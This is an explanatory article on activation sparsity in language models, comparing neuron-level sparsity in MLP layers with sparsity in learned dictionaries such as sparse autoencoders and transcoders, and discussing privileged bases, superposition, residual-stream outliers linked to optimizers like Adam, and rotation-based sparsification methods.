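# Activation sparsity in neurons and in learned dictionaries

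## Neurons, activations and dictionaries

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, called its *activation vector*. *Activation sparsity* means that most entries in this vector tend to be zero or negligibly small, with different entries being large on different tokens. Engineers care about sparsity because a computer can skip multiplications by zero. Researchers who study how trained networks work also care about it because, when only a few units are active on a token, they can examine each one and try to work out what it does.

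The trouble is that "units" can mean different things. Take Gemma 3 4B, a model whose weights Google published in 2025. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how many of its neurons they could set to zero while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tests. The answer was 58.56% on average, which leaves about 4,240 of the 10,240 neurons in each layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released a collection of small add-on networks that redescribe the same model's activations using a much longer list of learned units. Several of these aim for about 50 active units per token. So one layer, on one token, can have thousands of active units by one count and about fifty by the other, and both counts go by the name of activation sparsity. (The 4,240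 is an average and the 50 is a training target, so a particular token may land some way from either.)

Both numbers can be right. Seeing how takes some anatomy.

### Inside an MLP layer

Gemma 3 4B is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 34 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network or FFN) processes each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP.

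In the original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the MLP turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $y$ like this:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in that paper. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Then $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the result back to 512 numbers. The $b$ terms are constant offsets, which many later models drop.

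A *neuron* is one coordinate of $h$, read after the nonlinearity. It has a read direction (its row of $W_{\text{in}}$) and a write direction (its column of $W_{\text{out}}$). Ignoring the offsets, the layer takes the dot product of the input with the read direction and, if the result is positive, multiplies the write direction by it and adds that to the output.

For example, suppose a layer receives the input (2, 1) and has four neurons with read directions (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products are 2, −1, −1 and 3. ReLU turns them into 2, 0, 0 and 3, so two of the four neurons are active. If their write directions are (0, 1) and (1, −1), the output is 2·(0, 1) + 3·(1, −1) = (3, −1). The write directions of the inactive neurons don't affect the output on this token, so a program that could identify those neurons in advance could skip them.

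Current models mostly use a different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single expanding matrix with two and multiplied their results together, entry by entry:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

Here $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product and $\sigma$ is usually a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, while SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies $z$ by the logistic function of $z$. The gated layers that use them are called GEGLU and SwiGLU. In Shazeer's tests, both predicted held-out text better than the ReLU layer with parameters and computation held equal, though he offered no explanation for the improvement. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026)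 recounts, while the Gemma models use GELU.

A neuron in a gated layer is still one coordinate, now of $a$, but it has two read directions and one write direction. In Gemma 3 4B each direction is a list of 2,560 numbers, so a neuron has 7,680 weights. Each MLP layer has 10,240 neurons and therefore about 79 million weights. The 34 layers together have about 2.7 billion, more than half of the model's weights.

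The change affects how many neurons count as active. Suppose the toy layer again has gate values of 2, −1, −1 and 3, and the other matrix gives 1, −2, 0.5 and −1. GELU maps the gate values to about 1.95, −0.16, −0.16 and 3.00, and the products are 1.95, 0.32, −0.08 and −3.00. None of these is zero, so all four neurons are active by the rule used for ReLU, although the second and third products are much smaller in magnitude than the other two. Calling those two neurons inactive requires a cutoff, and Szatkowski and colleagues in effect chose one when they asked how much they could remove before accuracy suffered.

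The last neuron in the example is also strongly negative, something a ReLU neuron can never be. It subtracts its write direction from the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the positive and negative sides of each gated neuron as two separate units, which gives 20,480 for a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The algebra explains why. For a large positive gate value $g$, GELU returns almost exactly $g$, so the activation is close to $g$ times $u$, where $u$ is the neuron's entry of $W_{\text{up}}\,x$. And

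$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

A strongly positive activation therefore needs an input aligned with the sum of the two read directions, and a strongly negative one needs an input aligned with their difference. Because these directions differ, positive and negative activations can easily occur on different kinds of text.

### Four places to read a vector

A researcher can record a vector at four natural places around an MLP, and the neurons are one of them.

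| Place | Numbers per token in Gemma 3 4B | What the vector is |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input | 2,560 | What the MLP receives, after a rescaling step |
| Hidden activations | 10,240 | The neurons: $h$ in a ReLU layer, $a$ in a gated one |
| MLP output | 2,560 | The sum of the neurons' write directions, each times its activation |
| Residual stream | 2,560 | The running sum to which every layer adds |

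The residual stream needs a little more explanation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a view of the transformer in which each layer reads from a shared vector and adds its results back to it, without overwriting what is already there:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention adds its output first, and the MLP takes the updated sum as input. After the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, the stream is the token's starting vector plus 68 contributions, two from each of the 34 layers. Gemma 3 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and McDougall and colleagues record the rescaled output.

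The counts of 4,240 and 50 differ partly because they come from different places in the model, where the vectors have different lengths. The *Gemma Scope 2* collection has two main kinds of add-on network. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few active entries in a long list of learned directions. The collection's SAEs are applied to the MLP output, the residual stream and the attention output. A *transcoder* also uses a few active entries, but it predicts the MLP output from the MLP input. Neither kind takes the 10,240 hidden activations as input.

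Papers do not always distinguish between these places. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier work had compared learned units with the coordinates of the MLP output. Those coordinates are not neurons in the sense above, because each one mixes contributions from all 10,240 neurons.

### Bases and overcomplete dictionaries

Where the vector comes from is only half of it. The other half is which directions describe it.

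A *basis* is a set of directions, as many as the space has dimensions, in which every vector has exactly one set of coordinates. For example, two axes at right angles on a flat sheet of paper locate each point with a single pair of numbers. The hidden activations have an obvious basis, with one axis per neuron. The nonlinearity acts on each axis separately, which makes this basis *privileged*.

Now replace the two axes with three arrows of length one, 120° apart. Let $d_1$ point straight up, $d_2$ down and to the left, and $d_3$ down and to the right. The three arrows cancel: $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$. Adding the same amount to all three coordinates therefore leaves the point where it was. Go two units along $d_2$, and the point you reach has the coordinates (0, 2, 0), but also (1, 3, 1), and (−2, 0, −2), and endlessly many others. (On the ordinary axes it has just one pair, roughly −1.73 and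 −1.)

An *overcomplete dictionary* is a set of directions, like these three arrows, with more directions than the space has dimensions. A list of a vector's coordinates in the dictionary is a *code*. One vector has many codes, and training pushes a sparse autoencoder towards those with few nonzero entries, such as (0, 2, 0).

Real dictionaries have far more spare directions than the flat sheet, which had one. Those in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to about a million directions, for vectors of 2,560 numbers. If a dictionary has 262,144 directions that together span the whole space, the codes that exactly reproduce a single vector have 259,584 free dimensions, the number of directions minus the number of dimensions. In practice, an SAE matches the vector only approximately and allows no negative entries, but many codes are still possible.

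The MLP already contains an overcomplete dictionary. Its 10,240 write directions lie in a space of 2,560 dimensions, four per dimension, and the hidden activations are a code for the MLP output in that dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski use this when they keep only the largest activations and describe what remains as a narrow transcoder. The network computes this code itself, whereas the code from an SAE or a transcoder depends on a second network trained afterwards.

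### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The MLP comes with its own dictionary, but people learned others because single neurons are often hard to make sense of. Three terms from that work come up constantly.

A *feature* is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The field has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing firmly to any. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature to be a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Most work assumes that this structure is a direction and that the distance along it gives the feature's strength. A *dictionary feature* is one learned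 unit of an SAE or transcoder, and may not correspond to anything the network uses. McDougall and colleagues call their learned units "latents" to avoid confusing the two.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Another, in an image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Knowing that such a neuron is active tells you little about the input. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for polysemanticity, in which changing the neuron's activation must also affect the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

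*Superposition*, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The three arrows show how this could work, in an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each arrow represents one feature. When a single feature is active with strength 2, reading along its own arrow gives 2, and reading along either of the others gives −1, which a ReLU removes. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active. But if all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is identical to an empty input. This means superposition is useful only when features are rarely active together. It also makes the axes polysemantic, since all three arrows have a component along the vertical axis.

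It is less certain how well superposition describes real language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish it. In a simple counterexample from Shi and colleagues, two features lie at right angles in a two-dimensional space, each at 45° to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, yet the features don't overlap and there are no more features than dimensions.

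There might be better directions than those of the individual neurons, which was reason enough to look for them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a linear combination of neuron activations.

### Two senses of sparsity

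An MLP layer has *neuron sparsity* when few of its hidden neurons are active on a given token. It has *dictionary sparsity* when the code that an SAE or transcoder produces for that token has few nonzero entries.

Studies of neurons tend to report sparsity as a percentage, while studies of dictionaries report *L0*, the number of nonzero entries averaged over tokens. Converting one into the other can mislead, because a dictionary's percentage depends heavily on the width its builders chose. Fifty active entries are 0.3% of a dictionary with 16,384 directions and 0.02% of one with 262,144. The 10,240 neurons, by contrast, were fixed before Gemma 3 4B was trained.

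## What makes a basis privileged

A basis is *privileged* if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from its rotations. The neuron axes of an MLP form a privileged basis, but most other vectors in a transformer don't have one, at least in theory.

### The symmetry test

Suppose one layer computes $v = Au$ and the next layer multiplies $v$ by $W$. Pick any invertible matrix $M$ (one whose effect a second matrix, $M^{-1}$, can undo). Then replace $A$ with $MA$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$. The output is the same as before:

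$$(W M^{-1})(M A)\,u = W A\,u$$

But the vector between the layers has changed from $v$ to $Mv$, and its coordinates may look completely different. The network behaves the same with either set of coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean anything by itself. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this test to explain why word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens on entry to a model, have no privileged basis. Such vectors can still contain meaningful directions, such as the gender direction found by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", but the coordinates don't help us find them.

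Now put a ReLU between the two layers, and try rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45° anticlockwise, before and after it.

- Rotate, then apply ReLU: (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves it at (1.41, 0).
- Apply ReLU, then rotate: (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and the rotation takes it to (0.71, 0.71).

The results differ, and no weight matrix after the ReLU can absorb the rotation before it. Without the rotation, ReLU turns the vector (0, −1) into (0, 0), which every matrix leaves unchanged. If the rotation comes first, the vector becomes (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU turns that into (0.71, 0).

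A few changes of basis do survive, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the full list for several nonlinearities. With ReLU, one can reorder the coordinates, multiply each by a positive number, or do both. For example, swapping the entries of (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1). Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), and swapping its entries also gives (0, 1). Doubling the first entry of (1, −1) and tripling the second gives (2, −3), which ReLU turns into (2, 0), the same result as rescaling after the ReLU. The next layer's weights can then undo the rescaling by dividing by the same factors. Negative factors don't work, because flipping both signs before the ReLU gives (0, 1), while flipping them afterwards gives (−1, 0).

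Godfrey and colleagues also proved that, apart from sign and length, the coordinate axes are the only finite set of directions that all of these changes map onto itself. Someone who knew only which changes a ReLU layer tolerates could therefore find its neuron axes.

Neurons with smooth nonlinearities can still be reordered, but *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that GELU and SiLU allow no rescaling. GELU of 2 is about 1.95, while twice GELU of 1 is about 1.68. The gated layers of current models do allow some rescaling, because their second factor, $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, passes through no nonlinearity. One can multiply a neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by any nonzero number and divide its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by the same number without changing the output. If that number is −1, the neuron's positive activations become negative and its negative ones positive. Which of a gated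 neuron's activations count as positive is therefore a convention, although activations of opposite sign still occur on different inputs.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed the weights just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. A random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation, as the theory predicts.

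### Which vectors in a transformer pass

The hidden activations of the MLP have a privileged basis, but according to *Softmax Linear Units*, the token embeddings, residual stream and attention vectors do not. Each layer reads from the residual stream through one full matrix and writes to it through another, so those matrices can absorb a change of coordinates just as $A$ and $W$ did above.

The coordinates of an MLP's output are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time before the output joins the stream. This is another reason not to call these coordinates neurons.

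Transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it, usually by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotations and reflections preserve that size but a general invertible matrix does not, so the symmetry test for the stream covers only rotations and reflections. Many normalisation steps also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which singles out the axes, but one can usually fold the gain into the next matrix. In attention, one can rotate a head's queries and keys together without changing their dot products. Rotary position encoding, which most current models use, removes much of the freedom to do this because it acts on fixed pairs of query and key coordinates.

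*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) makes practical use of the stream's symmetry. It rotates the stream of a trained model, which leaves the output unchanged and makes the model's numbers easier to compress.

### Privileged, aligned, interpretable

Showing that a basis is privileged does not show that features align with it or that its neurons are interpretable. Features are *aligned* with a basis if each of them lies along one of its axes. A neuron is *interpretable* if a person can work out what it responds to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis only a "minimal condition" for asking whether features align with it.

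Features can fail to align with the axes of a privileged basis. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features lie at 45° to the neuron axes, and superposition makes complete alignment impossible because there are more features than axes. A neuron that corresponds to exactly one feature can still be hard to interpret, because people may find that feature hard to recognise. *Softmax Linear Units* leaves this possibility open.

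The main experiment in that paper shows how much the three can vary independently. Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each coordinate by its softmax (its share of the total after exponentiating every coordinate). This shrinks a vector more when its length is spread across many coordinates. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2, but SoLU shrinks the first to length 1.42 and the second to length 0.5. In blinded tests, the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a plausible explanation rose from 35% with GELU to 60% with SoLU, with smaller gains in the largest models. Both kinds of model have privileged neuron axes, so privilege alone can't explain the difference.

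SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the lost performance, but it also rescaled vectors that SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this let features spread unnoticed over many neurons at small magnitudes.

Privilege seems to make alignment with the neuron axes more likely. Godfrey and colleagues automatically counted how many units in image models matched concepts on a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the count fell as they rotated the representation away from those axes. They then trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block. Before rotation, its units matched far fewer concepts than the standard model's, and rotation did not reduce the count. In a third model, which also lacked a nonlinearity there, rotation increased the count. The result may not carry over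 to language models in detail, because the study used image models and a fixed concept list.

### Outliers in the residual stream

By the symmetry test, the axes of the residual stream should be nothing special. In trained models they are.

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers appear in single coordinates. In a vector with $d$ coordinates, a feature in a random direction contributes roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its strength to each. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of strength 100 would add about 3 to each one, and no coordinate would stand out.

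They studied a 200-million-parameter model with a stream of that width and counted any absolute value above 6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20–60 coordinates produced at least one outlier in a test batch of 131,072 tokens.

A cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so they also wanted a measure without one, and chose *kurtosis*. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, whose mean is $\mu$ and whose standard deviation is $s$,

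$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Many papers subtract 3 and report *excess kurtosis*, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

In an arbitrary basis, we expect a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian, because each feature points in a random direction. The standard way to generate such a direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector. An activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. The coordinates of one token's vector should therefore look like draws from a single Gaussian. At the other extreme, a vector of 1,280 numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has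 a kurtosis of about 1,278.

The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, it dropped to almost exactly 3, which is a good check on the measure.

High kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features might have Gaussian strengths. Kurtosis also measures only how large the outliers are, so *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also measures their persistence, the fraction of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier.

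Elhage and colleagues then went through the possible causes.

Their baseline model used LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own gain. Both operations depend on the axes. They also trained a model with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and uses one gain for all coordinates. This model performed as well as the baseline, and the tails of its activations were about as heavy or a little heavier.

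Floating-point arithmetic loses accuracy when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features on separate coordinates. With the new normalisation in place, the network should compute the same function after any rotation of the stream. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained model's weights. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and on average it rose by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

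That left the possibility that rounding affects the gradients during training. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In the *shared rotation* model, all the layers used the same rotation, so they computed in one set of coordinates while the stream between them used another. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same coordinates.

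Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline, so a transformer does not need the outliers. Kurtosis in the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both. After the rotation, just before the vectors entered an MLP, the shared rotation model had tails as heavy as the baseline's, while the independent rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the coordinates in which the layers compute, and they grow large only if many layers use the same coordinates.

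### Adam and the coordinate axes

After these tests, the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates.

For example, suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it changes both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam's first step follows it. This step is 27° away from the one Adam takes in the original coordinates, whereas SGD takes the same step in both.

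Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and a mechanism nobody had considered could still have been responsible.

The direct test is to train the same model with both optimizers. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis passed 100 under Adam but stayed near zero throughout training under SGD with momentum. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis in a model this small. The test used a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

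The results are less clear-cut in larger models. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with Muon, an optimizer that processes a matrix of gradients as a whole. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts step sizes along the matrix's singular directions, whereas Adam adjusts them weight by weight. Rotating the coordinates therefore rotates Muon's update with them. Park and colleagues also tested two changes to the model: a single shared gain in each normalisation step, and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings, which they still trained with Adam by default. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was as follows:

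| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon and one of the two changes | 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change |
| Muon and both changes | 0.04 |

Park and colleagues removed most of Adam from the training of a standard architecture by replacing it in the hidden layers, but this barely reduced outliers. Elhage and colleagues had also found outliers after removing the separate gains and keeping Adam. The likely explanation is that axis preference has several sources and that one can be enough to cause outliers. The model without outliers averaged 41.4 across ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model, and kurtosis stayed low over a trillion tokens in a longer run.

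Other work also points to more than one cause. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes architectural changes that make activations much smaller without replacing Adam. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that activations in ordinary transformers still become less Gaussian with KL Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, though more gradually than with Adam.

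A finding about outliers in an Adam-trained model may not hold for models trained with Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon in pretraining. Muon users generally still use Adam for the embeddings.

### Two kinds of privilege

A basis can be privileged by the architecture or by the optimizer. Architectural privilege follows from a layer's equations, so every model with that layer has it before training begins, and no rotation can remove it without changing the function. Privilege from the optimizer arises during training. Once training ends, one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, which removes the outliers without changing the model's outputs. The symmetry test detects only architectural privilege, but kurtosis can detect privilege from the optimizer.

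When an optimizer makes a basis privileged, it privileges the axes as a set, and which of them end up with large activations depends on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed. In the paper's own 51-million-parameter model, the dominant coordinate was number 207 under one seed and 263 under another. Three versions of Pythia-410m, an openly released model, had no overlap among their top three coordinates.

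In one Pythia-410m run, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. At the token where the outliers concentrate, their share of the vector's squared length then grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training.

McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps these coordinates large. Weight decay constantly shrinks every weight, so the coordinates stay large only if gradient updates offset the shrinkage. The raw gradients were about a hundred times too weak to do so. After Adam's per-weight rescaling, they were strong enough for the large coordinates, but for randomly chosen ones the push against decay stayed near zero. This is separate evidence supporting the view that Adam makes the basis privileged, although it doesn't explain why some large coordinates survive and others collapse.

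### Rotations between separately trained models

The residual stream can have a few huge coordinates even if its features don't generally line up with its axes. Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is one way to test whether they do. If the models learn the same features and those features lie on coordinate axes, one model's coordinates should be roughly a reordering of another's. If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates should instead differ by a general rotation.

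McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran this comparison on nine versions of Pythia-70m, whose stream has 512 coordinates. He fed the same text to two models and computed the rotation that best mapped one stream onto the other. He then tested the rotation with a sparse autoencoder trained on the first model. Applied directly to the second model, the autoencoder performed badly, and from the third layer on its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average vector. With the rotation in between, it recovered 85–99% of the variance.

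The rotations looked random. McCann measured their distance from no rotation as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matrix entries. The average was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32.00$. The nearest pure reordering was 29.6 away, only about 7% closer, and McCann finds that searching for the nearest reordering reduces the distance by as much for a random rotation.

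The outliers are compatible with the random rotations, since matching up three coordinates out of 512 would hardly change these distances. Together they suggest that training singles out a few coordinates and leaves most of the stream's features pointing in arbitrary directions. In layers with a ReLU, by contrast, individual neurons partly match across networks. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of the channels in between. The hybrid's accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the originals' at all but one layer. Unrestricted linear maps did better still, so the match is not complete.

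One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. He trained a separate autoencoder on each model and compared their learned directions without any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. A random rotation should have made these matches much weaker, because in 512 dimensions the best match among a few thousand unrelated directions has a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann attributes the failed transfer to the encoder, which converts activations into features, but that doesn't explain why the decoders' directions agree. Even after rotation, the firing patterns of matched features correlated at only 0.25–0.44 on average. Nobody has repeated the test on a model of the size people actually use.

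### Directions tied to the prediction

Guda (2026) proposes a third, content-dependent sense of privilege. Each possible next token has a direction in the unembedding matrix, which converts the final stream into token scores. Guda takes the predicted token's direction, removes it from the stream, and sorts what remains by how much it varies across prompts. The starting direction changes from prompt to prompt because the predicted token does.

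The structure Guda describes isn't a privileged basis by the symmetry test. Rotating the whole model rotates the unembedding directions along with the residual stream and keeps the angles between them the same, so the structure doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Guda argues that it should still be called privileged because it predicts behaviour.

The main evidence is an intervention on ten instruction-tuned models. About 70% of the way through each network, Guda applied a random rotation within a chosen group of directions at every step of generation. Rotating the group with the most variation changed the first token for 64% of prompts and often changed the kind of response. For example, a model asked to continue a story might start talking about the request instead. Rotating the next group usually left the first few tokens intact, then changed the content but kept the format. Rotating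 a random group of 12 directions changed the output only after about 23 tokens on average.

The first group holds the largest variation by construction, so scrambling it probably moves the vector further than scrambling the others, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Guda acknowledges that the random group is not a clean control, and that nobody has yet anchored the same analysis on other tokens to see whether the geometry depends on the predicted one. The pattern for the first token was also reversed in one of the ten models, GPT-OSS 120B, where that token changed more often when Guda scrambled the second group.

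## Why sparsity has no meaning without a chosen basis

A rotation can leave a model's output alone and still change nearly every number inside it, including which numbers are zero. A sparsity figure therefore describes a set of vectors together with the axes used to measure them. The argument has three premises:

1. Sparsity is a count of the coordinates that are zero, or close to it.
2. A vector has coordinates only in a basis, and a different basis usually gives it different ones.
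3. Switching between orthonormal bases (those whose axes have length one and meet at right angles) preserves lengths and angles, but not the number of zeros.

It follows that the count can't be a property of the vector alone. The first two premises are little more than definitions, and one example is enough to establish the third. Take the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, scaled so that each row has length one:

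$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $H$ are at right angles to each other, so multiplying by $H$ is a rotation. This rotation sends (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½).

| Measure | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| L0: number of nonzero entries | 1 | 4 |
| L1: sum of absolute values | 1 | 2 |
| L2: ordinary length | 1 | 1 |

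$H$ is its own inverse, so multiplying by $H$ again restores the three zeros. Whether the rotation creates or destroys sparsity depends only on the vector we apply it to.

### From one vector to many

Any single vector is 1-sparse in some basis, because we can point the first axis along it. If we place the second axis in the plane that this vector shares with another one, the other vector needs at most two nonzero coordinates. A third needs at most three, and so on. For the residual stream at 50 tokens in Gemma 3 4B, we can therefore always find a basis in which every vector has at most 50 nonzero coordinates out of 2,560. At least 98% of the coordinates are then zero, but we could get the same result with 50 lists of random numbers.

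A sparsity claim is worth making only if it covers many vectors in one fixed basis. If the choice of basis depends on data, the claim should also hold for vectors outside that data.

Some data isn't sparse in any basis. If we draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the data follows an isotropic Gaussian, which Elhage and colleagues point out looks the same in every orthonormal basis. About 8% of the coordinates will lie within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, whichever of these bases we use. So if real activations have far more near-zeros than this in some basis, we can conclude that they don't follow an isotropic Gaussian.

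The Gaussian case is also a useful baseline for methods that delete small coordinates. Suppose we keep a fraction $f$ of each vector's coordinates, choosing the largest in magnitude, and set the rest to zero. A formula in *LaRoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of the squared length that we lose:

$$\text{share lost} = 1 - f - 2\,t\,\varphi(t)$$

Here $t$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. Dropping the smallest half of the coordinates loses about 7% of the squared length, and dropping the smallest 40% loses about 3.5%, even though the data have no sparse structure. So being able to delete 40% of a vector's coordinates without much damage is only weak evidence of sparsity.

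Sparsity is different from having little variance in some directions. Suppose data in the plane consist of the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), all equally common. Every point is 1-sparse, but after a 45° rotation every point has two nonzero coordinates, each about 2.12 in magnitude. The variance is the same in every direction, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which data vary most, can't distinguish the sparse axes from the rotated ones. PCA does detect directions in which data hardly vary. When there are such directions, the same few coordinates can be large on every token, which isn't activation sparsity in the usual sense.

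### Rotating working models

Engineers rotate the residual stream for opposite purposes. The compression method QuaRot uses Hadamard rotations to spread outliers over all the coordinates, while LaRoSA rotates the stream to concentrate it in fewer coordinates, so that a processor can skip the weights that multiply the others.

Liu and colleagues first run 16 passages of text through the model and compute the principal components of each layer's inputs. These define a rotation $Q$ for that layer. For an input $x$ and a weight matrix $W$,

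$$W x = (W Q^{\top})(Q x) \approx (W Q^{\top})\, S_K(Q x)$$

The equality is exact, and one can compute $WQ^{\top}$ in advance. The approximation comes from $S_K$, which keeps the $K$ coordinates with the largest magnitudes on the current token and sets the others to zero.

At 40% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B rose from 5.47 to 5.64. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. With TEAL, which removes small values in the model's original coordinates, perplexity was 6.40 in the same tests.

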